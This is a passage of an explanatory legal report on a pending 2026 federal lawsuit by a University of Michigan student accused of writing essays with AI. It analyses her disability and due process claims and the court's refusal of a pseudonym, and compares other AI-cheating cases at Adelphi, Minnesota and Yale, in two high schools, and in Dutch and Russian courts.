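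The university in *Endres* went wrong on the second of those. An official gave the panel a professor's calculation that two students had only a 0.000036% chance of sharing the same six wrong answers. The student alleged that he hadn't seen the calculation before the hearing and had to wait down the hall while the official presented her case. When he later obtained the results for all 160 students, he found that more than two-thirds shared at least six wrong answers with another student. The Sixth Circuit held that, on his account, the university had violated his rights both by keeping him out of the room and by failing to tell him about the evidence.

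Doe's comparison outputs raise a similar problem, because a resemblance can seem like strong evidence when no one has checked how common it is. If OSAA relied on outputs that she never saw, her claim would be much like his. If OSAA emailed them to her before the meeting, as its procedures provide, she had the chance to respond that he was denied, and her claim would be much weaker. The Constitution gives her an opportunity to challenge bad evidence but doesn't guarantee that OSAA will be persuaded.

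#### Questioning the accuser

*Doe v. Baum* (6th Cir. 2018) was also a case against the University of Michigan. The university had found a student responsible for sexual misconduct, and he withdrew when he faced expulsion. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed his lawsuit, finding that he had received all the process he was due. The Sixth Circuit revived it, holding that when a public university has to choose between two people's accounts in a serious case, the accused student or a representative must be able to cross-examine the accuser before a neutral decision-maker.

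The law firm Vorys points out that cross-examination is unnecessary when a decision doesn't rely on testimony. The university would probably say that Doe's case relied on documents, which anyone can read without questioning a witness. She could reply that calling a style "unmistakable" is an opinion, and that OSAA could test it only by asking the instructor questions, such as how many times the instructor ran the AI and whether any of the outputs looked different from her essay. Her argument is sensible, but *Baum* involved the threat of expulsion, and a court might not extend it to a student on probation. Doe also says she can't cope with a live confrontation, so a *Baum* hearing would help her mainly if someone else asked the questions.

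#### The stalled appeal

Doe can reasonably object that her appeal is paused, but courts generally don't require a university to offer an appeal if the original hearing was fair. The university may even use the delay to argue that she sued too early. In *Endres*, the Sixth Circuit decided that a student's dismissal didn't become final until he had finished his appeals. That ruling was about the deadline for suing, but the university could apply the same reasoning here. Doe would answer that OSAA is enforcing the sanctions now.

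According to the law firm Steptoe, a Minnesota judge found in *Yang v. Neprash* that a student expelled over alleged AI use had received due process, because the student had detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. Doe would probably have to show that she lacked at least one of these, or that her disabilities made the chance to present evidence useless to her.

#### The accuser as grader

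Doe also objects that the instructor who accused her would grade her resubmitted essays. Littler's *Sixth Circuit Clarifies Discrimination Pleading Burden and Liability* describes a case in which the Sixth Circuit let a Miami University student sue over an allegedly biased disciplinary process. One official had both investigated the student and sat on the panel that judged him.

Doe's instructor made the accusations and later graded an essay, but OSAA decided whether the accusations were justified. Courts rarely review academic judgements such as grading. Judges also presume that officials are honest unless there is evidence of actual bias, and an earlier accusation may not be enough to show it.

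Her argument is stronger if resubmission amounted to a second investigation. If the instructor who accused her could reject the new essays as AI-written and leave the No Record grade in place, that instructor would be deciding the same factual question that *Endres* treats as disciplinary, this time without OSAA. Another instructor could easily grade the essays, which helps her under *Mathews*. She would have a harder time demanding a new grader as a disability accommodation, because accused students without disabilities would prefer one too.

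### Who could be ordered to pay?

The Constitution protects states, including state universities, from many lawsuits for money. The rules differ for each claim, which is one reason why lawyers bring all three together. This table shows roughly what Doe could get if she won:

| Claim | Court order changing her record or the process | Damages from the university | Damages from staff personally |
|---|---|---|---|
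| ADA | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| Section 504 | Yes | Yes, if the discrimination was intentional | No |
| Due process | Yes, directed at the responsible officials | No | Yes, unless they have qualified immunity |

Section 504 is the safest route to damages because a university gives up its immunity from such claims when it accepts federal money. Congress also tried to remove the states' immunity under the ADA, but the Supreme Court has upheld this only in part. The removal is clearly valid when the same conduct also violates the Constitution, so Doe's ADA damages may depend on her due process claim. If she adds a retaliation claim, she is likely to face a Sixth Circuit ruling from a case against Western Michigan University, which Hoff (2024) reported in *6th Circ. Backs University's Win In ADA Bias, Retaliation Suit*. The court held that Congress had no power to remove the states' immunity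 from retaliation claims under federal disability law.

Qualified immunity protects individual officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established the right they violated. The official in *Endres* received immunity because neither the Supreme Court nor the Sixth Circuit had yet held that cheating was a disciplinary matter. Michigan's staff can't make that argument, because *Endres* settled the point six years before OSAA's finding. They could still argue that no case clearly requires the same protections for a student who receives only probation, and they would probably succeed. Qualified immunity doesn't prevent a court from ordering officials to hold a new hearing or correct a transcript.

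Graduation could complicate Doe's request for a court order. In *B.S.*, the Sixth Circuit dismissed the ADA claim as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference, because the girl was no longer a student. Doe would have less to gain from a better disciplinary process after leaving Michigan, but her request might not be moot if a finding remained on her record.

### Could she win if she did use AI?

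In *Endres*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that the student's "guilt or innocence is not relevant to this appeal". Doe could likewise win parts of her case even if an AI wrote every essay. She could win an accommodation claim if she made a timely, specific request for written questions and OSAA refused it without a good reason. She could win a due process claim if OSAA hid evidence from her and she lost something that due process protects.

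Proving that the university's procedure was unfair might not gain her much. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that students suspended without proper hearings could recover no more than a dollar in nominal damages if the suspensions were justified, unless they proved that the unfair procedure itself had harmed them.

The claim that staff punished her for her disability depends far more on whether she actually used AI. If she did, the university has an obvious explanation for the finding that doesn't involve her OCD, and she would need something like evidence that OSAA excused students without disabilities who had done the same thing.

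She could lose all three claims even if she wrote every word herself. The staff may have made an honest mistake about her style, she may never have asked clearly enough for a change to the meeting, and a court may decide that probation and a missing grade are too minor for due process to apply. Proof that she wrote the essays would make it easier to persuade a judge or jury that she was treated unfairly and that the punishment harmed her, but it wouldn't show that she requested an accommodation or that the punishment was serious enough to require due process.

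## What has the court decided so far?

The court has not ruled on whether the university broke the law or whether an AI wrote Doe's essays. Its only ruling with published reasons came on 28 July 2026, when Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let Doe sue under a pseudonym. A company that tracks AI-cheating lawsuits reports that the court also denied Doe a preliminary injunction in May, but doesn't give the judge's reasons.

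### The test for suing under a pseudonym

Federal lawsuits are normally public, and so are the names of the people who bring them. Rule 10(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the title of a complaint to name every party. Judges in the Sixth Circuit can make an exception under *Doe v. Porter* (2004), but only if a plaintiff's privacy interests "substantially outweigh" the presumption that court proceedings are open. In *Order Granting Jane Does Motion to Proceed Pseudonymously* (2019), a federal judge who did grant a pseudonym listed the factors that guide the decision:

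- whether the plaintiff is challenging something the government did;
- whether the lawsuit will force her to disclose information "of the utmost intimacy";
- whether it will force her to disclose an intention to break the law;
- whether she is a child.

The plaintiffs in *Porter* were a Tennessee family who objected to Bible classes in public schools. The appeals court let them stay anonymous because the lawsuit exposed their religious views to neighbours who might harass them, and because the children were very young.

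Doe's position was weaker. She is suing a public university, which should count in her favour, but she is also suing four staff members under their real names. Her lawsuit doesn't require her to admit to planning a crime, and an undergraduate is almost certainly an adult. Her request to use a pseudonym therefore depended mostly on whether her mental health is a matter of "utmost intimacy".

### How the judge answered her arguments

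Doe argued that suing under her own name would cause "a severe stigmatic and reputational injury" that a later victory couldn't fully cure, because it would publicly link her to an accusation of dishonesty and a psychiatric diagnosis. According to the excerpts in Reason, Judge Michelson found this "unsupported" and held that speculative fears can't outweigh the presumption of openness. Evidence of a specific harm, such as a clinician's statement that publicity would worsen Doe's OCD, might have helped. The word "unsupported" suggests that Doe offered little such evidence.

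She also argued that claims of academic dishonesty would affect her ability to practise as a physician. The judge replied that career prospects don't count under *Porter*, citing a University of Akron case that lists earlier rulings against students who made the same argument. A pseudonym might not have protected her much anyway, because the common application for American medical schools asks whether a college has ever disciplined the applicant for misconduct. She would probably have to disclose OSAA's finding unless someone overturned it. A pseudonym would do more to keep the accusation from future patients and employers who search for her name.

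Doe's best argument was about her "mental health conditions, treatment, and disability-related accommodations". Judge Michelson wrote that Doe had cited no authority for treating these as matters of utmost intimacy, and that many rulings go the other way. In the Akron case, a court had already decided that a student's ADHD, anxiety and depression didn't qualify. The judge also cited a 2025 case in which a dental student had to use his own name too, even though his lawsuit would reveal that classmates had called him a stalker and that he had had side effects from ADHD medication.

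Doe relied on one case, *Doe v. Streeter*, which involved sexual abuse and child pornography. Nobody had opposed the pseudonym in that case, but Michigan opposed Doe's. Courts treat victims of sexual assault as the clearest example of people who deserve anonymity, and the judge saw little resemblance between their cases and a dispute about accommodations for "not uncommon" mental health issues.

Doe may have had slightly more legal support than the ruling suggests. Eugene Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes another ruling that lists mental illness among the subjects on which courts have allowed pseudonyms. But under that ruling, a medical issue is not a sufficient reason by itself, so the list probably wouldn't have changed the outcome of her request.

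Judge Michelson also pointed to protective orders, a milder remedy that the Akron court had preferred. A protective order limits who can see or share sensitive material in a case, so it could keep Doe's treatment records and her clinicians' letters out of the public file while leaving her name in it.

An outsider, Charles Blackwell, had asked to join the case to oppose the pseudonym. The judge refused the pseudonym and then denied Blackwell's motion as moot.

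### Was it a good ruling?

The ruling follows precedent closely. As the judge noted, most students who challenge college discipline have to sue in their own names. The Yale student accused of using AI also lost his anonymity. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Pseudonymity for Student Challenging University Discipline in Non-Sexual-Assault/Harassment Case* describes a similar decision about a student whom Emory University suspended over an AI learning tool he had helped build.

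There are good reasons for the presumption. A federal court is a public institution whose orders bind other people. When a plaintiff in another case wanted to use initials, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio repeated the rule that the public has a right to know who the parties are. Names let reporters check a plaintiff's story and let witnesses come forward. Naming the plaintiff is also fairer to the defendants, since Doe accuses an instructor of biased grading and disability discrimination, and anyone who looks up the case can find the instructor's name.

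Suing under their real names is hardest on students with a disability that other people can't see. To sue under the ADA or Section 504, Doe has to show that she is disabled, so she can't leave her diagnoses out of the complaint. A protective order would hide the details of her treatment but not the fact that she says she has OCD and generalized anxiety disorder, which Judge Michelson's order mentions. It therefore wouldn't prevent what she seems to fear most, that anyone searching for her name could find the diagnoses and the accusation together.

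Suing under her own name also works against her aim of stopping the university from sharing its misconduct finding. Federal privacy law already keeps the finding fairly confidential, and a public lawsuit would tell far more people about it than the university is likely to. People would still remember the case even if a court later cleared her record. Some students who have been treated unfairly will reasonably accept probation and a reflective essay instead of suing.

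Judge Michelson observed that there is "no shortage" of disability discrimination lawsuits in which plaintiffs use their own names. Those lawsuits show that many people are willing to sue openly, but not how many others stayed silent because they were unwilling to do so. The First Circuit, the appeals court for much of New England, gives that problem more weight. In a case about a former student of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it sent a trial judge's refusal to allow a pseudonym back for reconsideration under a new test. The test allows anonymity in exceptional cases, including those where a refusal would deter similar people from suing and those that grow out of an earlier proceeding that the law keeps confidential. Doe might have had a better chance under that test, although she would still have had to show that her case was exceptional.

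The decision looks right under Sixth Circuit law, but that law places a heavy burden on disabled students. A court could ease that burden without keeping a plaintiff anonymous for the whole case, for instance by allowing a pseudonym until it has decided whether her claims are strong enough to proceed. But only the staff she accuses would be named during those months.

### The preliminary injunction

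Doe also wanted the court to protect her record while the case continued. According to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), the court denied a preliminary injunction in May 2026, and a motion to dismiss was pending when GradPilot last updated the page, no later than June.

Neither event has independent confirmation. GradPilot sells help with admissions essays and a tool that checks them for AI writing, so its tracker is partly advertising. But the tracker gives the docket number, 2:26-cv-10451, and its entry on the Yale injunction matches reports in the legal press, so it is probably right about Doe's injunction too.

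A judge in the Sixth Circuit weighs four things before granting a preliminary injunction:

1. how likely the plaintiff is to win the case;
2. whether she will suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. whether the order would cause substantial harm to other people;
4. whether it would serve the public interest.

Harm is irreparable if neither money nor a later court order could put it right. A plaintiff who can't show that such harm is likely will usually lose the motion, however strong her case.

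That may have been difficult for Doe. If she wins, the court can order the university to correct her transcript, and she can complete a 1,000-word essay without losing her place there. A missed graduation date or a lost year of medical school applications would be much harder to repair, but she would have needed evidence that one of these was imminent, beyond the allegation in her complaint.

*Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the Yale student's request for an injunction failed for lack of sufficient injury. An injunction would have put him back in class, but the judge reasoned that it wouldn't exonerate him or prevent disclosure of the suspension. Similarly, a judge could pause Doe's probation, but OSAA would still have found her responsible, and she might still have to disclose that to a medical school.

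Students with more at stake have had more success in court. In *Doe v. University of Michigan* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan granted another student a partial injunction against the university. He had completed every requirement for his degree when someone accused him of sexual assault, and he faced possible expulsion.

The court might instead have refused Doe's request because it thought she was unlikely to win. That would be worse for her, but it wouldn't decide the case. At this stage the judge only predicts the outcome, often before the parties have exchanged documents or questioned witnesses. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), a deaf student had won a preliminary injunction that made his university pay for a sign language interpreter. The Supreme Court said that a court's findings at the injunction stage don't bind it at trial, and sent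 the case back for a trial on who should finally pay for the interpreter. So the refusal of an injunction doesn't mean that Doe has lost or that the court believes she used AI.

The university can keep the probation and the No Record grade in place for now. Doe could have appealed the refusal immediately (the deadline is usually 30 days), but there is no report that she did.

### What happens next?

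After the July ruling, Doe can continue under her own name, appeal or drop the case. Some appeals courts will review a judge's refusal to allow a pseudonym before the rest of the case is over. In one such appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal even though the plaintiff did not want to be publicly linked to felony convictions that an Ohio court had sealed (Millett, 2025). Doe's appeal would probably be difficult too, because *Porter* leaves the decision largely to the trial judge.

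If Doe continues, the next important step is the motion to dismiss, which the judge could grant only in part. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilgart-Griff v. Regents of the University of Michigan*, Judge Michelson did that in March 2026 in another lawsuit against the university, brought by students who alleged that officials had punished them for pro-Palestinian advocacy. In Doe's case, the judge could, for example, keep the claim that OSAA refused her an accommodation and dismiss the claims for damages against individual staff.

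That ruling wouldn't settle who wrote the essays. Another federal judge noted that a motion to dismiss isn't the time to resolve factual disputes when letting part of a lawsuit by eight fired university workers go ahead, according to Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against University of Michigan alleging repression of pro-Palestine protesters* (2026). If any of Doe's claims survive, her lawyers can demand documents from the university, including OSAA's decision letter and the instructor's AI comparison outputs.

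As of 5 December 2026, the court has decided that Doe can't sue under a pseudonym and, according to GradPilot, has denied her a preliminary injunction. It is not known to have decided whether her claims are legally valid, and it has not decided whether the university discriminated against her, whether its procedure was fair or whether she used AI. Nobody seems to have reported a refiled complaint, an appeal, a decision on the motion to dismiss, a settlement or a withdrawal since July.

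## How have courts ruled on other students accused of using AI?

American courts have mostly sided with schools. GradPilot's tracker lists six lawsuits over accusations of AI use, including Doe's. Only Orion Newby, an autistic student at Adelphi University in New York, has won. A doctoral student expelled by the University of Minnesota lost in both federal and state court. The other three cases, against Yale and two public school districts, have no reported final ruling. None of these courts has decided whether staff mistook signs of a disability for AI writing.

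### Newby v. Adelphi University

Newby enrolled at Adelphi, a private university on Long Island, in August 2024. He has Level 2 autism, which means he needs substantial support, and he joined Bridges, the university's paid support programme for autistic students and others with similar conditions. His World Civilizations professor knew this, according to the opinion of the Supreme Court, Nassau County, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026).

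On 7 November 2024 Newby submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam that he had worked on with a Bridges tutor. The professor gave it a zero, met him on 20 November and reported him the same day. Turnitin's AI detector had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated.

The professor had other reasons too. Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, reports that he found the essay, including phrases such as "apostolic journeys", too advanced for a first-year student. The essay also left out required details and cited works that the course hadn't assigned. Tutoring could explain some of this. Newby's mother described going through his essays with tutors "sentence by sentence", which could easily add vocabulary he wouldn't use alone. It might also raise doubts about how much of the wording was his, but Adelphi accused him only of using AI.

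The two sides disagree about what Newby said at the meeting. The professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar and can generate text. Newby says he mentioned a tutor's help with grammar.

He sent Adelphi a written denial, with results from two other AI detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT (a different product from GPTZero). Both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer notified him that he was responsible. He had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or Adelphi would block his course registration. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

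The next day the professor emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and advised Newby to remind the officer that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed on 5 December, objecting that he had received neither a fair hearing nor an adviser. The same officer rejected the appeal two days later and wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence good enough.

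### Why Newby won

Newby sued in July 2025 under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging official decisions, which also covers private universities. The judge reviews whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules, rather than deciding the accusation afresh.

On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding, for four reasons:

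1. The professor's email undermined his own report, on which the whole case rested.
2. Adelphi gave Newby no opportunity to consult an adviser, although its code of conduct promises one.
3. The integrity officer didn't consider the two detector results in Newby's favour.
4. The same officer made the decision and handled the appeal, so the appeal that Adelphi promised meant little.

The email is probably the weakest of these. The professor may have been withdrawing the accusation, or only telling Newby how to keep the case open. In court papers the following year, he still argued that the essay looked AI-written.

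The other three reasons depend on what Adelphi had promised its students. The university argued that only its academic integrity code applied, and that the right to an adviser came from a separate code of conduct. Judge Marber replied that the code of conduct covers student misconduct in general and makes no exception for plagiarism. If it had made one, Newby would have had a harder case.

The judge ordered Adelphi to clear his record and cancel the sanction. She didn't send the case back for a new hearing, and she denied all his other requests, including a tuition refund. The immediate penalty had been a workshop, and his mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs to overturn the finding. Adelphi said it was "evaluating" the decision, and there is no report that it appealed.

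### Did the court find that Newby wrote the essay?

Judge Marber made no finding about who wrote Orion Newby's essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he hadn't used AI to cheat. She objected that the officer had ignored the two favourable detector results, but she didn't decide whether those results were right or whether Turnitin's detector is accurate.

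The judge didn't rule on disability discrimination either. Newby argued in his lawsuit that Adelphi failed to consider how his disabilities might affect the "voice" of his essay, which is very close to Doe's argument. The opinion mentions his autism only as background, so Doe can't cite the ruling to support the idea that a disability can make writing look artificial.

GradPilot points out that some reports wrongly call this a federal ruling. The court's name may add to the confusion, because New York's "Supreme Court" is a state trial court, and the state's highest court is the Court of Appeals. Judge Michelson doesn't have to follow the ruling in Doe's case, and neither do other trial judges in New York.

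Judge Marber denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss and decided the whole case for Newby in the same order. Steptoe describes the ruling as a denial of the motion, which might suggest that the case continued. The opinion describes only the meeting with the professor and an exchange of written messages, not the misconduct hearing that Steptoe mentions.

### The University of Minnesota expulsion

Haishan Yang was a third-year doctoral student in health economics when he took an exam remotely in August 2024, while travelling to Morocco. He had eight hours to write three essays, according to TechSpot, and could use notes and books but not AI.

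Four faculty members graded Yang's exam and suspected that he had used AI. Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026) reports that one of them ran the exam questions through an AI program and found similar answers. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) says that some of Yang's phrasing matched ChatGPT's exactly. The graders also thought that his answers differed from his earlier writing and contained ideas the class hadn't covered.

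This comparison was better evidence than the one Doe's instructor allegedly made, because the grader seems to have given the AI only the questions. But neither account gives the length of the exact matches, which matters because two economists could easily write the same five words about insurance but probably not the same 40.

In a 35-page response, Yang denied using AI. His academic adviser, who had been on the faculty for 45 years, also defended him and said there was no strong evidence of cheating, according to Racket (2025). The university offered Yang an informal resolution, which would have meant expulsion, or a formal hearing, and he chose the hearing.

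Yang had an advocate, and both sides presented evidence and questioned witnesses before a panel of five faculty members and students. When his advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the comparison, the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel "does not create new evidence" at hearings. New answers might have been informative, but Yang had known about the AI evidence for months and could have prepared his own test.

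The panel unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing rather than relying on AI detectors. It also pointed to his irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. The university expelled him, a vice provost upheld the decision, and he lost his legal status as an international student.

#### The two rulings

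Yang sued university officials in federal court in January 2025, seeking reinstatement and more than $4 million. The judge denied a preliminary injunction two days after Yang filed, according to PacerMonitor's *Yang v. University of Minnesota* (2025), and dismissed the lawsuit on 31 October.

Yang claimed that the expulsion was arbitrary, violating substantive due process, and that the procedure was unfair, violating procedural due process. To win the first claim, he had to show bad faith or a substantial departure from academic norms, and the judge found neither. On the second, the judge found the university's process sufficient, and also held that the claim was premature because Yang hadn't used all the remedies available under state law.

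Reports differ on whether Yang could file the case again. LCW writes that the court dismissed it without prejudice, which would let him refile. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student’s AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports a dismissal with prejudice, which would bar refiling, but mentions only the substantive due process claim. Both are probably right, because the judge seems to have dismissed that claim permanently but left Yang free to refile the procedural one.

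Yang had also asked the Minnesota Court of Appeals to review the expulsion, and he lost there too on 2 February 2026. He complained about interruptions, time limits on his case and a link to AI-generated evidence that he received only at the end of the hearing. The court found no violation of the university's procedures and held that he had received a full hearing after months of notice.

The appeals court considered whether "substantial evidence" supported the panel's finding, not whether its own judges would have reached the same conclusion. It therefore didn't need to test how well the graders could recognise AI writing. Most teachers do this poorly, which is a weak point in the panel's reasoning, but the exact matches and the irrelevant sources didn't depend on the graders' skill.

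Some of Yang's other lawsuits were still open in February 2026, according to Brown. The Minnesota Daily reported that he had also complained to the state's human rights department of discrimination based on his national origin.

### The Yale executive MBA case

Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur, was studying part-time at the Yale School of Management when he took a four-hour exam in spring 2024. Students could consult books but not the internet. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026), a teaching assistant flagged only his out of 72 exams. It was 30 pages long, while almost all the others were under 20. According to Government Technology, the assistant also noticed its elaborate formatting and "near perfect punctuation and grammar".

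A professor then ran some of the answers through GPTZero, which rated them as likely to be AI-written. At least one answer overlapped substantially with what ChatGPT wrote in response to simple prompts. The professor added that Rignol did relatively badly on the question where AI tools helped least. This evidence is clever but fairly weak, because many students do badly on one question in an exam. It would be much stronger if no other student's marks had followed the same pattern.

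On 30 July 2024 Yale asked Rignol for the Word document behind the PDF he had submitted, and it sent several reminders. He had written the exam in Apple Pages, not Word, but didn't tell Yale until a hearing on 8 November. He sent the Pages file an hour later and asked to bring in his laptop the following week. That evening Yale suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI. The committee's chair said that in ten years no other student had declined to produce documents, according to Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*. The committee later found that he had used AI and gave him an F.

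#### The national-origin claim

Rignol sued Yale in February 2025. Yale is private, so the constitutional right to due process that Doe relies on doesn't apply to it. Rignol's claims include breach of contract, defamation and violation of Title VI, a federal law that bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. He argues that AI detectors mistake the formal, structured prose of non-native English speakers for AI writing.

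Rignol's discrimination claim against Yale is the closest American parallel to Doe's theory that staff misread her disability, and it has a similar weakness. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Even if GPTZero were biased against French writers, Rignol would have to show that Yale meant to treat him worse for being French. Current research also gives little support to the claim of such bias. Doe can also argue that the university failed to accommodate her disability, but Title VI imposes no comparable general duty to accommodate.

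Yale has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. Its lawyers argue that the discrimination and contract claims are legally deficient and that the statements Rignol calls defamatory are privileged and at least substantially true, according to a news report on the law firm Nesenoff & Miltenberg's website (2025).

#### Rulings so far

On 31 March 2025 Judge Sarah Russell refused to let Rignol sue under a pseudonym, because embarrassment alone doesn't outweigh the public's interest in open courts. The Yale Daily News reported that Yale had argued anyone could identify him by searching for details in his complaint.

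On 5 May the judge denied Rignol a preliminary injunction. He wanted to graduate with his class, but she found that neither a break in his studies until autumn nor the F would cause irreparable harm. Money could make up for lost earnings, and he hadn't named any specific opportunity he would lose. According to Poets&Quants for Execs, she contrasted him, a "financially successful professional", with undergraduates in similar cases. Doe might have used that contrast to her advantage, since she is an undergraduate who hopes to go to medical school.

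The case also shows a drawback of suing. In March 2025 the court allowed Yale to examine Rignol's laptop and other devices (Keller, 2025, *Yale Can Examine Student's Electronics In AI Cheating Probe*). Michigan could ask for the same in Doe's case. An honest student with a full edit history might welcome the search, but it could also expose private messages or medical records.

In November 2025 the judge paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). By August 2026 Rignol had filed a third amended complaint with 13 claims, and the case appeared to be far from trial. He now also alleges that Yale punished him for conservative political views.

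### Two high school cases

The main question in a case from Hingham High School in Massachusetts was whether using AI broke the rules. A student and a partner used AI on a history project about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. The student had "indiscriminately copied and pasted text", including material the AI had made up, according to the Ars Technica article *School did nothing wrong when it punished student for using AI*. His parents argued that the school's handbook that year didn't mention AI. They wanted the court to raise his grade to a B and clear his record before he applied to college, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

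School officials testified that students knew how to recognise plagiarism and dishonesty, according to Route Fifty's *Judge rebuffs family’s bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024). On 20 November 2024, a federal judge denied a preliminary injunction, finding that the school had reasonably concluded the student broke its rules. The judge added that federal courts do not exist to set aside school administrators' decisions, according to Hingham Anchor's *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue. GradPilot had found no final outcome by its 2026 update.

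In May 2026, a father filed *Kato v. Palo Alto USD* in a California federal court after Turnitin gave his son's essay on *The Crucible* a score of 76% AI. GradPilot is the only source here for the details of the case. The complaint alleges sex and race discrimination, based partly on statistics showing that the software flagged boys in the class far more often than girls. It also alleges that administrators ran the boy's handwritten rewrite through Turnitin without the family's consent.

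A single class may be too small to show much. In a made-up example, Turnitin flags six students in a class of 15 boys and 15 girls, and five of the six are boys. At least five of the six would be boys about 8% of the time by chance alone. Even a clear difference between boys and girls could mean that more boys had used AI. The case was still pending when GradPilot last updated its page.

### The Dutch rulings on AI in student work

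Dutch judges have looked more closely at the evidence. In summer 2026 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for disputes between students and universities, decided three AI cases together. It held that a university must prove AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. American universities often need only show that cheating was more likely than not.

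One student won his case against the University of Groningen. He had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the bibliography of his marketing thesis, and it introduced errors. An earlier version of the bibliography contained no invented sources, but the university still found fraud. The main text cited three works that weren't in the bibliography, and the university assumed that an AI had made them up. The judge searched online and found a suitable source for each. He concluded that the student had been careless and that the right response was a lower mark. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) notes that judges rarely check a thesis themselves and usually ask whether the university followed its rules.

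A master's student in Rotterdam lost her case. Her programme allowed AI only if students declared what they had asked it and what they had used. She submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another, and she had let ChatGPT compile her bibliographies from scratch.

The case of a law student in Maastricht, who denied using AI, is more relevant to Doe. Her literature reviews contained wrong years, titles, page numbers and journal names. She said she had worked from memory and incomplete notes, with little time and a poor internet connection, and that she had dyslexia and other conditions. The judge checked the notes she submitted and couldn't find the errors in them. She lost because fraud was the best explanation, although there was no conclusive evidence. That is hard to reconcile with "beyond reasonable doubt", since the best available explanation can still be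 doubtful.

The judge tested her disability as an explanation by looking for signs of it in her other work, rather than rejecting it in principle. Doe's older or supervised essays would allow a similar check.

### Do students win only on procedure?

GradPilot argues that students who win do so on due process, not because a court finds the AI detector wrong. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) similarly attributes Newby's success to the process. This fairly describes most of the Adelphi ruling, but one win does not establish a pattern.

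Judge Marber's ruling rested on evidence as well as procedure. Her first reason was that the professor's email left the finding without a valid basis, which is a judgement about evidence. Her third reason involved both, because a fair procedure required Adelphi to consider evidence that contradicted Turnitin. "Due process" is a slightly misleading label for the ruling, since she enforced Adelphi's own rules, not the Constitution. GradPilot lists a refused disability accommodation among the reasons students win, but no student in the six cases it tracks has yet won for that reason.

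The other half of the theory, that schools win when they follow a fair process, has better support from the Minnesota case. It doesn't explain the Yale case, in which the court denied Rignol an injunction because he couldn't show irreparable harm.

American judges have avoided ruling on detectors largely because they can decide these cases without doing so. In New York and Minnesota, they asked whether the university had good enough grounds and followed proper procedures, which a judge can answer without deciding how often Turnitin is wrong. The absence of a ruling against detectors is therefore very little evidence of how accurate they are.

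Courts elsewhere have gone further. A court in the Russian republic of Tatarstan upheld the reinstatement of a linguistics student whose university had expelled her after its plagiarism software flagged some of her thesis as AI-generated. According to *Суд признал незаконным отчисление студентки из-за подозрений в использовании ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, the student argued that the software had labelled the same text as both human and AI-written. The judges held that the software's report was only probabilistic and that nobody with the necessary expertise had checked it properly, so it couldn't serve as the sole, indisputable proof of dishonesty. She also received 60,000 roubles. The Groningen student also won on the evidence, though that case didn't involve a detector.

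The kind of evidence seems to matter at least as much as the procedure. Invented sources or facts hurt the students' cases in Hingham, Rotterdam and Maastricht. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld the dismissal of a master's student over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. A judge can check whether a book exists without knowing anything about AI, but it is much harder for a court to verify whether formal prose or a detector score shows AI use.

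### Which of these cases does Doe's resemble?

Doe's case has something in common with both the Adelphi and the Minnesota cases. The Michigan column below depends largely on her allegations.

| | Adelphi | Michigan | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of university | Private | Public | Public |
| Main evidence | Turnitin score, style, content | Style, AI comparison outputs | Matches with ChatGPT, irrelevant sources, testimony |
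| Who decided | One official | Apparently one official | Five-member panel |
| Internal appeal | Rejected by the same official | Stalled | Rejected by a vice provost |
| Penalty | Workshop | Probation, essay | Expulsion |
| Outcome in court | Student won | Pending | Student lost twice |

The publicly known evidence against Doe looks more like the evidence against Newby. Both instructors thought the student's writing style indicated AI use, and both students said a disability helped to explain that style. Nobody has reported an invented source in Doe's essays. The AI comparison outputs in her case are weaker evidence than those in the Minnesota case.

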